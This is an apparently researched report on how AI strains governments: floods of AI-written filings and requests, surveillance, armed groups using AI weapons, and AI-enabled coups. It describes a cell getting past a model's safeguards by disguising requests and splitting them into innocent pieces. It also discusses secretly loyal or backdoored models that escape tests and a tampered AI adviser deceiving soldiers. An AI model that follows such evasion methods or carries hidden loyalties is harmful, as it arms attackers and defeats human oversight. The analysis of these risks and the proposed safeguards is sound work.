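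Such inventions take up courts' time, since someone has to look for each missing case. By April 2026, Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, had counted more than 1,200 instances of courts penalising people for AI errors (OPB, *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system*, 2026). In October, Susan Griffin, an appeal judge in British Columbia, warned that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to AI filings (Mach, *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*, 2026).

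**Information requests.** US federal agencies received a record 1.7 million requests for public records in 2025. David Cuillier of the University of Florida estimates that 29% of requests to the Education Department in July 2026 were written at least partly by AI, up from almost none before 2025, as reported in Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Is Flooding Public Records Offices With Requests* (2026).

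Companies send many more requests, because AI can turn public records into sales leads. Two of them, SmartProcure and Pursuit, each send about 180,000 a year. A third, NationGraph, claims to send 10,000 a day, which would exceed the federal total within six months. The extra work is hardest on small offices. Chautauqua County in New York hired a paralegal after its requests doubled.

British authorities report similar trouble. Staff have told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the country's information law, that AI-assisted requests can be very long, repetitive and hard to interpret. The ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that AI may explain the rise in requests in 2025, but advises that authorities can generally handle such requests under existing law. *Freedom of Information in the news* (Miller, 2026) reports an ICO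 poll in which about 12% of people said they had made a request because an AI suggested it. Authorities that fall behind risk enforcement action, which the ICO took against one council in December over its backlog (Miller, 2026).

**Planning and public comments.** The evidence is mostly individual cases. Those described by Schmitz and colleagues include consultations on local development plans in Britain, environmental assessments in Germany and energy policy in Japan. German and Japanese authorities dismissed responses in batches, which seems to have worked. Nobody has reliably counted how many planning objections people write with AI or measured how much building those objections delay.

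**Tax and benefits.** Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, had 55% more cases in 2025 and attributed most of the increase to AI. Some submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages. In Britain, benefits appeals have risen by more than 60% since 2022, according to Computer Weekly. The rise coincides with growing use of AI, but that doesn't show that AI caused it. The magazine's columnist estimated that having an AI agent contest a council tax band costs about 12 pence.

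There is much less evidence on fraud. Schmitz and colleagues found people in Brazil using AI-generated medical certificates to claim disability benefit. But there seems to be no published estimate of how much tax or benefit fraud involves AI, or of how many synthetic identities government registers contain. Successfully hidden fraud is hard to count, so the lack of estimates does not show that the problem is small.

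Even when a surge in complaints or court cases is visible, its cause is often unknown. For *Generative complaints*, Rosenbaum obtained three years of monthly figures from a dozen British complaints bodies and found a broad rise, but none of the bodies seemed to have formally analysed AI's part in it. US state courts received 12.5 million civil cases in 2023, up from 11.3 million in 2022, and Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts* reports that court administrators do not know whether AI caused the increase.

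### What governments gain

The quickest defence against a flood of submissions is to make submitting them harder again. Australia has considered charging for information requests, and Japanese officials blocked some internet addresses from a consultation. Fees and compulsory appointments work, but they deter poor and vulnerable people most, including many with a good claim.

Governments can instead use AI to raise μ. They introduced AI tools in 21 of the 84 flooding cases, for example to summarise opinion in planning responses or to detect forged medical certificates. If such tools let the office in the table close 150 cases a day, it could take on 110 a day and clear each in 0.025 days on average, half the original time. No agency in the survey has come near this, because most of the tools handle only one step and many laws forbid fully automated decisions.

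AI also makes it cheaper to find wrongdoing. The US Treasury credited machine learning with helping it recover $1 billion in cheque fraud in the 2024 financial year. Bullock and colleagues argue that AI could also make tax audits fairer. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has audited at a high rate low-income workers who claim a particular tax credit, partly because their returns are simple enough for basic software to check. More capable systems could examine the complicated returns of the rich, whereas Samuel Hammond predicted that audits would collapse.

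Electronic payments are an older and better-tested example of technology making an economy easier for the state to monitor. A card payment leaves a record with the bank, which cash does not. Bullock and colleagues credit the move away from cash with helping to suppress black markets in countries such as India. Third-party records also matter for tax. The IRS estimates that people misreport about 1% of income when employers report it and withhold the tax, but 55% when nobody else reports it. Cryptocurrencies have partly offset the gain in visibility because they can conceal who made a transaction, even though they publish every one.

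Better information helps only if officials act on it. Bullock and colleagues describe a trial in which a model identified bogus firms and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. The tax department still followed up slowly and inconsistently because it had no procedure for handling the warnings.

### How cheap monitoring becomes excessive

Labour costs used to limit surveillance. In 1989, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, employed about 91,000 full-time staff and relied on even more informants to watch 16 million people. AI can listen to calls, read messages and track faces for a small fraction of that cost. Bullock and colleagues expect authorities to enforce existing rules more strictly, as with Tesla's rolling stops, and to watch parts of life they previously left alone.

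Police in China's Xinjiang region used a data platform that combined checkpoint records, phone data and personal files to pick out suspects. Human Rights Watch found that it flagged people for behaviour as ordinary as using too much electricity. According to leaked official documents, it flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017, and the authorities sent 15,683 of them to internment camps. The platform was far less capable than current AI and still needed thousands of police to gather data and make arrests.

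Statistical evidence also suggests that surveillance strengthens rulers. *AI-tocracy* (Martin Beraja and colleagues, 2023) found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest, and that the purchases reduced later protests.

Democracies could move in the same direction through a series of reasonable decisions. Schmitz and colleagues recommend digital identity checks for the services most exposed to flooding, so that an agency can limit each person to a fair number of requests. The checks also give the state a record of who asked for what, and could discourage people from complaining about the state.

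Fear of rare attackers adds to the pressure. *The Shattered Leviathan*, a blog critique of Bullock and colleagues, argues that they assume rational opponents who want power or money and can be deterred or included by a state. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had more than 10,000 members and over $1 billion in assets, and it was neither deterred nor placated. Stopping such a group early might mean screening everyone's requests to AI systems for signs of harmful intent, which the critique concedes would begin to resemble a very intrusive surveillance state. Such screening might still fail, because many innocent requests look the same as a plotter's.

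Some technical designs could reduce the conflict between privacy and control. Bullock and colleagues favour systems that share a single fact without revealing the rest of a person's record. A benefits office, for example, could confirm that someone lives in the country without seeing where else they have been. These designs protect people only if the law stops officials from demanding the full record.

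### Where each effect is stronger

The evidence suggests that agencies can be overloaded where officials must read free text and respond to each submission. Courts are the clearest case, followed by offices that handle information requests and benefit appeals. Public consultations are less vulnerable because an agency can group similar comments and answer each argument once, though it learns less about what the public wants.

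The state has the advantage where third parties report data in a standard form, as with wages and card payments. It also has the advantage when it watches streets, phones and political opponents, where too much control is a greater danger than too little. For complex business income and synthetic identities, the evidence does not yet show who is ahead.

No agency in these cases has lost a governing function. Courts deserve the most attention because they are hard to expand. Only Congress can create more permanent federal judgeships. If delays became so long that businesses settled most disputes through private arbitrators, those arbitrators would have begun to take over the courts' role. The filing figures do not show that happening yet.

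## Armed groups with AI weapons

Judges and tax inspectors can work only where nobody can drive them out by force. Armed groups in several countries now fly cheap drones, and a few people have used AI to design weapons or plan attacks. AI could make armed groups harder for a state to defeat, although armies and police forces are adopting it too. There are few documented cases as of late 2026, and much of the writing on AI-armed rebels is prediction.

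### Why the monopoly on force matters

A state holds Weber's monopoly on force as long as it decides who may use force and can usually punish those who use it without permission. It can hold this monopoly even though private guards carry guns and some people in every country commit murder.

A state's other functions depend on its ability to control violence. If a gang can shoot a tax inspector and escape punishment, shopkeepers will pay the gang instead, and witnesses will stop testifying against it. People also obey a state partly because it protects them. The New Atlantis' *A Shakeup Is Coming for the Nation-State* argues that a government that cannot keep its people safe eventually loses its legitimacy.

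Rebels threaten the state's monopoly on force, but Barrett-Taylor and Ford argue in *Eroding Sovereignty in the Age of "War as a Service"* that states are also giving it away to technology companies. Armies now rent software and computing from firms such as Amazon, Microsoft and Palantir, so their ability to fight depends on those firms continuing the service. A government may find such a supplier hard to replace, but it can regulate or sue a company, which it cannot do with a guerrilla band.

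### How AI could weaken it

AI could reduce the number of people needed for an attack. Rebel movements usually need local people's help to find, feed and hide recruits, and this dependence restrains them. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) point out in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that groups with close local ties risk losing recruits and money if they kill indiscriminately. A group that uses drones in place of fighters and chatbots in place of engineers has less reason to keep local people's support.

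AI weapons could also let armed groups attack from further away. Terrorists have long made up for poor weapons with ambushes and suicide bombers. *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism* (Fishman, 2026) argues that weapons able to find their own targets would let people who are unwilling to die attack with similar accuracy.

Distance also used to protect states, because an enemy had to fight its way to bases deep inside their territory. The New Atlantis gives two examples from June 2025 of how this has changed. Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia in cargo trucks and struck bombers as far away as Siberia, using AI trained to recognise the aircraft. Israel launched drones from inside Iran against radars and missile sites. But both attackers were states with large intelligence services, so these operations are weak evidence of what a militia could do.

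Precision is becoming cheaper, and Fishman thinks this matters most to groups that can tolerate mistakes. An army that aims at a particular vehicle and hits a bus instead faces political consequences. Terrorists often attack unprotected civilians, so a crude system may be good enough for them. They can run open-weight models on their own devices, where no company monitors their use.

Finally, a state may find it harder to identify attackers, because someone who launches a drone from another province leaves less evidence than a gunman at the scene. That would make the threat of punishment less effective at deterring violence. But a movement that wants to rule has to identify itself so that people know whom to obey and pay taxes to.

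Ruling also takes many people. AI might help a small group frighten officials out of a town, but the group would still need members to patrol the streets and settle disputes. AI weapons therefore seem more likely to create places that nobody governs than to create new governments.

### What armed groups have done by late 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the best-documented case of an armed group using AI to design weapons. A cell in northern Yemen used the company's model, Claude, in place of human software engineers on three rocket and missile programmes. It ran several copies of Claude at once and gave each a role, such as writing code or checking it. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but the cell got others through by hiding their purpose and splitting the work into innocent-looking pieces.

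The cell test-fired one guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, because within hours the members asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic found no evidence that they had put a working weapon into service, and it banned their accounts. By then they had built simulation tools that work without Claude, so the programme may have continued. The area is controlled by the Houthis, an Iran-backed movement that seized the capital, Sana'a, in 2014. But AGSI's *AI Is Reshaping the Yemen Battlefield* notes that Anthropic did not attribute the cell directly to them.

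Anthropic also found a small team in Russia, probably freelancers, developing a swarm of attack drones that could select and strike people without human approval. The team had tested its software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real hardware. It claimed to have Russian state funding, which Anthropic could not confirm. The case shows that a small team can now attempt such a project, although this one was not a rebel group.

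**Drones.** Armed groups use drones widely, but mostly with human pilots. Kempkey and colleagues cite figures showing that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022, with another 260 in the first half of 2023. Most of this growth came before capable chatbots were common. Cartel members have reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly attack drones, though the attacks were increasing before those reports. The paper concludes that "human skill, not AI knowledge" has spread so far.

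**Attack planning.** In January 2025 a US soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel after asking ChatGPT about explosives, according to police. Small Wars Journal's *Artificial Intelligence and the Structural Drivers of Political Violence* (2026) cites research by Clara Broekaert and Lucas Webber, who describe a surge in 2025 in plotters using AI to learn, visualise an attack and refine their tactics. Such help can make an individual more dangerous, but it does not give anyone control of territory.

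**Impersonating a commander.** In September 2026 the Houthis attacked along Yemen's Red Sea coast and advanced on the port of Mocha, which Tareq Saleh's National Resistance Forces held for the government side. During the advance, a recording circulated in what sounded like Saleh's voice. The speaker told soldiers that advances and retreats were a normal part of war and ordered units to pull back towards Mocha. An online commentator with about half a million followers helped spread the recording. The Houthis took the city on 10 September.

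Saleh's media office accused the Houthis of making the recording with AI. According to Ynet's *Houthis accused of using AI to fake Yemeni general's retreat order* (2026), nobody has independently verified that AI was involved or established whether the recording affected the troops. Saleh's side had a motive to blame a forged order, which is a less embarrassing explanation for a retreat than a defeat.

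An earlier and better-established case comes from a war between states. In March 2022, hackers posted a faked video on a Ukrainian television station's website in which President Volodymyr Zelensky appeared to tell his soldiers to lay down their arms. The video was crude, Zelensky quickly denied it, and there is no sign that any unit obeyed. Voice cloning has improved greatly since then.

Saleh's office responded to the recording by telling people to trust only statements from its official channels. This is sensible, but it makes those channels a more valuable target. If an enemy blocks them, soldiers may ignore genuine orders that arrive by other means. A convincing fake could weaken obedience even after everyone knows it is fake, because it gives soldiers a new reason to doubt the next order.

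**Propaganda.** Supporters of Islamic State were using AI-generated newsreaders by 2024. In August 2026 the Yemeni news site Al-Montasaf reported that activists and specialists claimed a Houthi video of strikes on government vehicles contained AI-generated scenes (*Using Artificial Intelligence*). The site is strongly hostile to the Houthis, so the claim needs independent confirmation. Fishman expects open-weight models to meet terrorists' propaganda needs whatever the large AI companies do. That seems likely, but nobody appears to have measured how many recruits such material brings in.

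### Whether small groups gain more than states

Fishman concedes that states and large companies lead in building the most capable AI, but argues that terrorist groups are better placed to use crude versions because they accept failures and badly need to improve their odds. AI also helps the least skilled people most, by turning "mediocre engineers into good ones and non-engineers into builders".

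Fishman bases this argument on incentives and offers no count of attacks to support it. He expects attacks with autonomous or partly autonomous weapons within a few years, though he accepts that fighting in Ukraine and the Middle East shows the technology is unfinished. Slow adoption so far does not reassure him, because he and his colleagues wondered in 2007 why al-Qaeda was ignoring social media, and three years later the group was adopting it in earnest. Fishman declares a commercial interest as a founder of Cinder, which sells safety tools to AI companies.

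Kempkey and colleagues treat the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism as the number of attempts multiplied by the share that succeed and the severity of each success. They think AI-assisted planning is likely to raise the first two. They are less sure about severity, because attackers still need materials, money and organisation. Some of their claims are much better supported than others.

| Claim | Basis |
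|---|---|
| Cartel drone attacks rose steeply after 2020 | Counts of attacks, with no evidence that AI caused the rise |
| About 98% of terrorism deaths occur in countries in conflict | The Global Terrorism Index |
| Failing states are more likely to host groups that attack abroad | A statistical study of 197 countries from 1973 to 2003 |
| AI-assisted planning will produce more attacks and more successes | Some documented plots, plus judgement about future AI agents |
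| AI will help separate armed groups to work together | Judgement, with no known precedent |
| Smaller wars will make loss of control over AI more likely | Judgement, which the paper calls its most speculative |

The paper's probabilities concern only the direction of each change, so a "likely" increase could still be tiny. All the forecasts assume that armed groups obtain highly capable AI.

States gain from the same technology. AGSI, citing CNN, reports that 100 to 200 US military personnel were in Saudi Arabia in September 2026 to support its campaign against the Houthis. They gave Saudi forces a targeting tool that officials compared to Maven, the American system that combines satellite images and other intelligence to help commanders choose targets. AI-assisted planning had helped the United States manage strikes on about 1,000 targets at the start of its war with Iran in February. By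 contrast, the Yemeni cell used a commercial chatbot, and its one test failed.

Surveillance gives states a further advantage, since they can order telephone companies to cooperate. Anthropic found that someone had used Claude to help build a monitoring platform for an intelligence service in Mali, where the army is fighting jihadist insurgents. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards across all three mobile operators. It can recognise a speaker's voice after a change of SIM card and flag possible secret meetings. It can be used against peaceful opponents as easily as against insurgents. Anthropic's ban did not stop the platform, because it runs on local models.

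AI's effect on armed groups may depend largely on whether it favours attackers or defenders. Black (2026), in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, expects that AI could change this balance and strengthen non-state groups. Kempkey and colleagues note that the war in Ukraine may point to an advantage for defenders, because cheap drones and constant observation have made massed armoured attacks ruinously expensive. If the same is true in civil wars, a state could stop a rebel advance more easily but would struggle to retake a province it had lost.

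### Grievance as another source of violence

AI could also give people new reasons to attack. *Beyond Misuse*, Yannick Veilleux-Lepage's April 2026 report for West Point's Combating Terrorism Center (summarised by Small Wars Journal), traces these grievances to lost jobs, to governments that fail to regulate AI or use it against citizens, and to personal harm, such as an injury that someone blames on an AI system.

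Two conditions make these grievances more dangerous. The first is an "accountability gap", in which responsibility is spread over so many developers, companies and agencies that victims cannot find anyone to hold accountable. The second is a "tempo problem", in which AI spreads faster than institutions adapt, so people conclude that lawful complaint is useless. Veilleux-Lepage regards that conclusion as the most consistent precondition for political violence.

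Expected targets include data centres, AI executives and local politicians. If these are better protected, attackers may turn to researchers on open campuses or to power substations. Some might attack mainly to show that AI facilities are badly guarded and so force governments to regulate them.

Such attacks don't require AI weapons, because an angry person can use a rifle or petrol. The argument therefore holds even if Fishman is wrong about drones. But it rests on historical precedent and theories of political violence, and it does not show that such attacks would make a country ungovernable. For example, when the Luddites began smashing textile machinery in England in 1811, the government sent about 12,000 troops and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the state survived without difficulty.

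The grievance argument matters most for how a state should respond. The New Atlantis predicts that strong states will respond to the threat from drones by monitoring their citizens more closely. By Veilleux-Lepage's account, closer monitoring would add to the grievances against the state, whereas rules that hold someone responsible for AI's harms would reduce them.

### Why cheap weapons broke some states and not others

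Cheap weapons have spread before, with very different results. When pyramid schemes collapsed in Albania in 1997, crowds looted more than half a million weapons from army depots and the government lost control of the south for months. Soldiers and police had deserted before the looting, so the guns were more a result of the state's collapse than its cause. Many Swiss households keep army rifles, and Switzerland is among the best-governed countries in the world.

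Armed groups have already used drones against governments, with mixed results. Islamic State dropped grenades from shop-bought drones in Mosul, but Iraqi forces with American-led air support retook the city in 2017. In Myanmar, rebels used large numbers of drones in an offensive that began in October 2023, and captured a regional army headquarters the next year. The army then acquired more drones and won back some towns. Syrian rebels also had drones when they took Damascus in December 2024, but they faced badly paid conscripts who mostly did not fight, and the government's allies, Russia and Iran, were too stretched to rescue it.

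The states that survived generally had soldiers who were willing to fight, or a foreign ally prepared to fight alongside them. Rebels did best where they had local support and the army was already falling apart. Research cited by Kempkey and colleagues supports this. One study, using a statistical method designed to separate cause from effect, found that state weakness helps terrorist groups survive.

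Yemen shows how much politics can matter. CTC Sentinel (2026) describes how the Houthis built tribal alliances through marriage and mediation well before they took Sana'a. Their opponents have often fought one another. In December 2025, southern separatists backed by the United Arab Emirates seized most of the government's territory, according to the Washington Examiner's *Saudi-allied government in Yemen seizes all UAE-backed territory in lightning offensive*. Government forces with Saudi air cover then defeated them in under a week. The Middle East Institute reports that Saudi Arabia pays the government's soldiers and controls the committee that commands them.

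An attack from a distance can badly damage such a coalition. CSIS's *Houthis Strike Military Parade with Ballistic Missile, Drones* describes an August 2019 attack in Aden that killed a leading separatist commander. His followers suspected that an Islamist party on the government side had helped the Houthis, and within ten days they had driven the government out of Aden, its temporary capital. Nothing indicates that the attack involved AI. It succeeded politically because the allies already distrusted each other.

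### What would count as a loss caused by AI

For AI weapons to have caused a loss of governability, an armed group would have to keep the state from governing a substantial area, and the state would have to be unable to recover that area on its own. There would also have to be good evidence that the group would have failed without AI, such as interviews showing that a garrison left its post because of a cloned voice, or a pattern of groups with AI weapons taking towns that similar groups without them could not take.

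A state can also lose authority over territory it still holds. If judges and mayors across a region resigned because armed groups could use small drones to attack them at home, the state could no longer enforce the law there.

Mocha comes closest to meeting the test, because the Houthis took a city and a stretch of coast beside a major shipping route. *Yemeni government forces drive Houthis from Bab el-Mandeb Strait* (Ghobari and Azhari, 2026) reports that in early October government forces retook most of the coast they had lost in September, but needed heavy Saudi air strikes. The state therefore could not restore its authority on its own.

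The case does not meet the test because nobody has shown that AI was the cause. There is no proof that any unit obeyed the recording, and other explanations are sufficient. i24NEWS reports that the Houthis gave up open desert to concentrate on the coast. Saleh, in a statement carried by RTHK (2026), blamed an offensive "planned and supported by Iran". Yemen's government had also lacked a monopoly on force for more than a decade, so there was little state control left to undermine. No other publicly known case comes closer to meeting the test. The evidence would be much stronger if a state with loyal, well-paid soldiers lost a province to a small group with AI weapons.

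## Seizing a government from inside

A coup is an illegal seizure of power by people who already hold positions in the state, such as army officers or a president who wants to rule without parliament. Soldiers can protect a government from rebels, but not from a coup that they join. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, about half of which succeeded. Very few took place in established democracies.

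Coups have always needed people to carry them out. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could do those people's work, letting a few plotters, or even one, take over a stable democracy. They wrote the paper for Forethought, which researches the consequences of advanced AI. They assume AI that outperforms top human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons design and hacking. They think the greatest danger comes from heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies.

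### Why a coup needs cooperation

In August 1991, a group of Soviet hardliners confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home and declared a state of emergency. Boris Yeltsin, president of the Russian republic, resisted from its parliament building in Moscow. The head of the KGB told Viktor Karpukhin, commander of its elite Alpha unit, to storm the building with 15,000 troops and arrest Yeltsin, according to The Irish Times' *KGB general who refused to obey orders and arrest Yeltsin*.

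The assault never took place. Yeltsin later said that 20 Alpha commanders had refused one by one, despite threats of court-martial and execution (*Yeltsin Says Yes to 20 Men Who Had the Guts to Say No*, Los Angeles Times). The coup collapsed after three days. The Moscow Times (2019) also attributes its failure largely to commanders who would not carry out their orders.

There is little serious doubt that the plotters had enough troops and could not get them to attack. The details are less certain, because officers had reason to exaggerate their resistance once the coup had failed. Other Alpha officers recalled that Karpukhin at first meant to obey. Pavel Grachev, who commanded the paratroopers, told The Moscow Times (2011) that he and his deputies had refused an order to arrest Yeltsin. Yet Grachev had attended planning sessions for the coup earlier that month.

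Refusing an order does not stop it if the person who gave it can find a willing substitute in time. In October 1993 Yeltsin, by then in conflict with parliament, had tanks shell the same parliament building, and Grachev was his defence minister. In the United States in 1973, the attorney general and his deputy both resigned rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon, and the next official in line dismissed him.

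Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) explains why a few soldiers are sometimes enough to carry out a successful coup. Most officers want above all to avoid fighting one another, so they side with whoever they expect to win. Plotters therefore rush to the radio station and announce that the coup has already succeeded. Davidson and colleagues cite a 1967 coup in Dahomey, now Benin, that took 60 troops and a 1981 coup in Ghana that took 10. Even these small groups depended on thousands of other soldiers staying in their barracks.

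Rulers still need the cooperation of censors, police and clerks after a coup, and the most capable of these are also the most dangerous to them. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, Gunitsky (2026) describes how dictators usually choose loyal mediocrities and then govern badly. An AI workforce that was both capable and obedient would free them from having to choose between competence and loyalty.

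### The arithmetic of refusal

If each of n participants independently refuses with probability p, the chance that nobody refuses is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls as n grows. The middle column below uses p = 5%.

| People needed | Chance that none refuses, if they decide independently | Chance that none refuses, if refusals cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 77% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 90% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 90% |

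Real refusals are correlated, because soldiers hear the same rumours, share the same commanders and watch what their colleagues do. Grachev said that after refusing he telephoned Karpukhin, who agreed not to act either. Alpha's officers reportedly took a poll and concluded that the order was illegal. The last column shows an extreme case, in which everyone obeys in nine crises out of ten and each person has an even chance of refusing in the tenth. The average refusal rate is still 5%, but adding people barely changes the plotters' odds. In the tenth crisis, about half the force refuses at once and the coup probably fails, much as it did in 1991.

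The calculation also assumes that a single refusal ends the plot, which often isn't true. If a plot of 100 people can survive up to five refusals, its chance of success in the independent model is 62% instead of 0.6%. The figures therefore show only that a plot with fewer participants has fewer chances to fail, not the odds of any actual coup.

Copies of an AI model would act even more alike than the clustered soldiers. Ten thousand robots that run the same model and receive the same order will mostly respond in the same way, so together they add little more to n than one soldier does. This could help a plotter greatly, but if the model reliably refused to take part, the plotter would lose the whole force at once.

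### Forces loyal to one leader

Davidson and colleagues use the term "singular loyalty" for AI that openly puts one person's orders first. In their military scenario, generals in an arms race replace soldiers with robots and drones because they fear falling behind a rival. The head of state, who is often the formal commander of the armed forces, insists that the machines obey him. The designers train the machines to follow both the law and the commander, without specifying which takes priority. When he orders the machines to act against the legislature, some of them obey.

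A head of state or a very senior officer could try to seize the government with autonomous weapons. Such a person would need enough of these weapons to take the capital without soldiers, and enough authority to shape how the weapons treat orders. Soldiers can refuse to take part in a coup, but their refusal would no longer prevent it. The army would not have to be fully automated, as long as the remaining human units did not intervene.

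In a civilian takeover, a popular president could seize control without weapons by putting AI into the ministries and demanding that it follow his directives, with only minimal legal checks. Officials who might have resigned, leaked documents or gone on strike would no longer work there. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) similarly argues that human limits constrained earlier expansions of the American presidency, and that AI would remove those limits.

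People might permit such systems because institutional leaders have legitimate authority, and it is hard to specify when a machine should defy them. In a constitutional crisis, for example, an AI system might have to decide which of two authorities is right about the law, perhaps after one of them has given it false information. War or a natural disaster would also leave less time to debate how the systems should be designed.

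### Hidden loyalties

Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a secretly loyal model as one that someone has intentionally made to advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing this. The person most likely to do this is the head of a leading AI company, though a government official, a senior employee or a foreign intelligence service might also try.

Many engineers work on each new AI model today and could notice if a chief executive tampered with it to give it a hidden loyalty. Such tampering would become much easier if AI took over most of the research, because the chief executive could then direct the work with almost no human witnesses. Models with the hidden loyalty would help build their successors and pass it on, and eventually an army would buy weapons that run on one of these models.

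In this scenario, the army's inspection fails to catch the tampering when it buys the weapons. The army might test them carefully, but the tampering would have happened years earlier inside a private company, and the inspectors might have weaker AI than that company. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) reports that researchers can already give open-weight models hidden loyalties that escape behavioural tests. That is still far short of passing a loyalty down through generations of models into an army's weapons.

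### Exclusive access to the strongest models

A third possibility is that a few people gain exclusive access to AI far more capable than anyone else's. They might then outplan and outmanoeuvre every opponent without any tampering or a robot army. Company executives could claim they need such access for their work, and senior officials could demand it on national security grounds.

The plotters would also need a long lead over other developers. Davidson and colleagues expect rising costs to reduce the number of competitors, and governments may merge the remaining projects for security reasons. Once AI can do AI research by itself, the leader could quickly extend its lead. In an estimate they cite, Davidson gives a 40% chance that the first four months after full automation would bring as much progress as three years at recent rates. Rivals could then no longer match the plotters, and automation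 would also have removed the employees who might have exposed them.

The plotters could use this advantage to hack military systems or secretly build weapons in automated factories. They could also use it in ordinary politics, finding legal loopholes and running better campaigns until a president faced no effective opposition. In one of the report's scenarios, officers tamper with an AI adviser that most of the army consults, so that it tells everyone the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. This serves the same purpose as announcing the coup from a radio station, but each soldier hears it privately from a source he trusts.

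Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), who work with the AI testing group Apollo Research, describe in *AI Behind Closed Doors* how such a lead could grow unnoticed. The paper examines internal deployment, meaning a company's use of a model that only its own staff can access. The most valuable internal use is AI research, since each improvement speeds up the next. A company therefore has a reason to use its best model internally first, and perhaps to release less and less. Outsiders would judge the company's power by its public products while its private models moved further ahead. The paper warns that this "undetected power accumulation" could disrupt democratic institutions, gradually or abruptly.

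Some delay before release is already normal. OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024 and still had not released it when Davidson and colleagues finished their report in April 2025. Companies often use this time for safety tests, so a delay alone isn't evidence of a plot. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders know little about internal deployment, so they argue mainly from companies' incentives.

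### History and projection

There is good historical evidence that coups have depended on people who obey or stand aside, and have failed when enough of those people refused. The claim that AI could replace soldiers and officials is mostly projection. Hacking has come closest to the assumptions of April 2025, now that models can break into AISI's hardened test network unaided. But no army has replaced its soldiers with machines that could hold a capital. So far, governments have mainly made announcements about replacing officials. Russia's digital minister has said that AI could replace half of the country's officials, and the United Arab Emirates plans to hand half of its federal operations to AI agents within two years.

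Gunitsky, who developed his argument with the security researcher Bruce Schneier, doubts that rulers can escape dependence on other people. Somebody has to build, maintain and retrain the AI, and a ruler cannot judge that work. He compares these engineers to Rome's Praetorian Guard, which protected emperors and sometimes replaced them. An engineer could delay a warning by a few hours or adjust what the ruler sees. Most autocracies would also have to rent their AI from foreign suppliers. By the arithmetic above, a ruler who relied on five engineers instead of 100 officers would be less likely to face a refusal, but could still face one. The objection would be weaker if AI could maintain itself. Gunitsky does not expect that in the foreseeable future, though he met a prominent researcher who did.

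Officials can also resist automation within government. A Chinese system called Zero Trust compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for offences such as embezzlement. Local governments began to abandon it in 2019, under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Lian, 2026) adds that a government that can detect dissent still needs people to suppress it, and those people can shirk or disobey.

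Exclusive access looks less likely while several companies are close in capability. In June, Cotra (2026) observed in *Could a company overpower nations?* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of one another, although she fears that rapid automated research could end this. A company would also have to defeat its own government, which has an army and can see the company growing. For this reason, *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis published in Forethought's newsletter, puts the routes led by an AI company's chief at only about 8%. It estimates a total chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up in control of humanity's future, and most of that total involves a head of government. These figures assume that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. They come largely from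 the author's intuition, so the ranking of the routes is more useful than the percentages.

Steckler (2026) argues in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* that seizing military power is much harder than many people in AI safety suppose. He is writing about AI acting on its own. His objection applies less to human plotters, because a president or general already has an office, lawful access to the systems and a presumption that subordinates should obey.

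Plotters would also have to trust their AI. Davidson and colleagues accept that a coup carried out with deceptive, misaligned systems might last only until those systems took power for themselves.

### Proposed safeguards

Most of the proposals try to restore the need for cooperation. Davidson and colleagues recommend that companies share their strongest capabilities with many independent parties, including their boards, auditors, legislators from more than one party and trusted foreign governments. If a capability is too dangerous to share, they recommend that several of these parties at least see records of its use. Stix and colleagues propose written rules on who may use an internal model, a board to oversee its deployment, and reports to selected staff and government agencies on what it can do. They also reviewed more than 20 passed or proposed laws in the United States and the European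 Union, and found that most could already be read as covering internal use.

Audits would look for hidden loyalties in the models, their training data and the code that trains them. Auditors need good access and AI comparable to the company's own. They also need independence, which American policy does not currently guarantee. In September 2026 the heads of large AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive the results. A board may catch a rogue engineer, but it is a weak defence against a chief executive who dominates it.

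Davidson and colleagues propose that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and let no one person direct enough systems to stage a coup. Using several suppliers would make refusals more independent, because a flaw in one supplier's robots would not affect the whole army. That benefit disappears if all the suppliers design their products with the same company's AI. Erica De Bruin's *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), an earlier study of divided armed forces, found that forces outside the army's command make coups less likely to succeed, but that creating a new one can provoke officers to attempt a coup.

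The hardest proposal to implement is that military AI should refuse illegal orders, because someone has to decide what the law means. Davidson and colleagues find problems with each candidate. If the AI follows the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, that person gains enormous power. If it defers to a committee or a court, that body could stage a coup. If it interprets the text by itself, a clever plotter may find a loophole that human officers would have rejected. Their modest recommendation is to test the rules in advance on huge numbers of strange and disputed cases.

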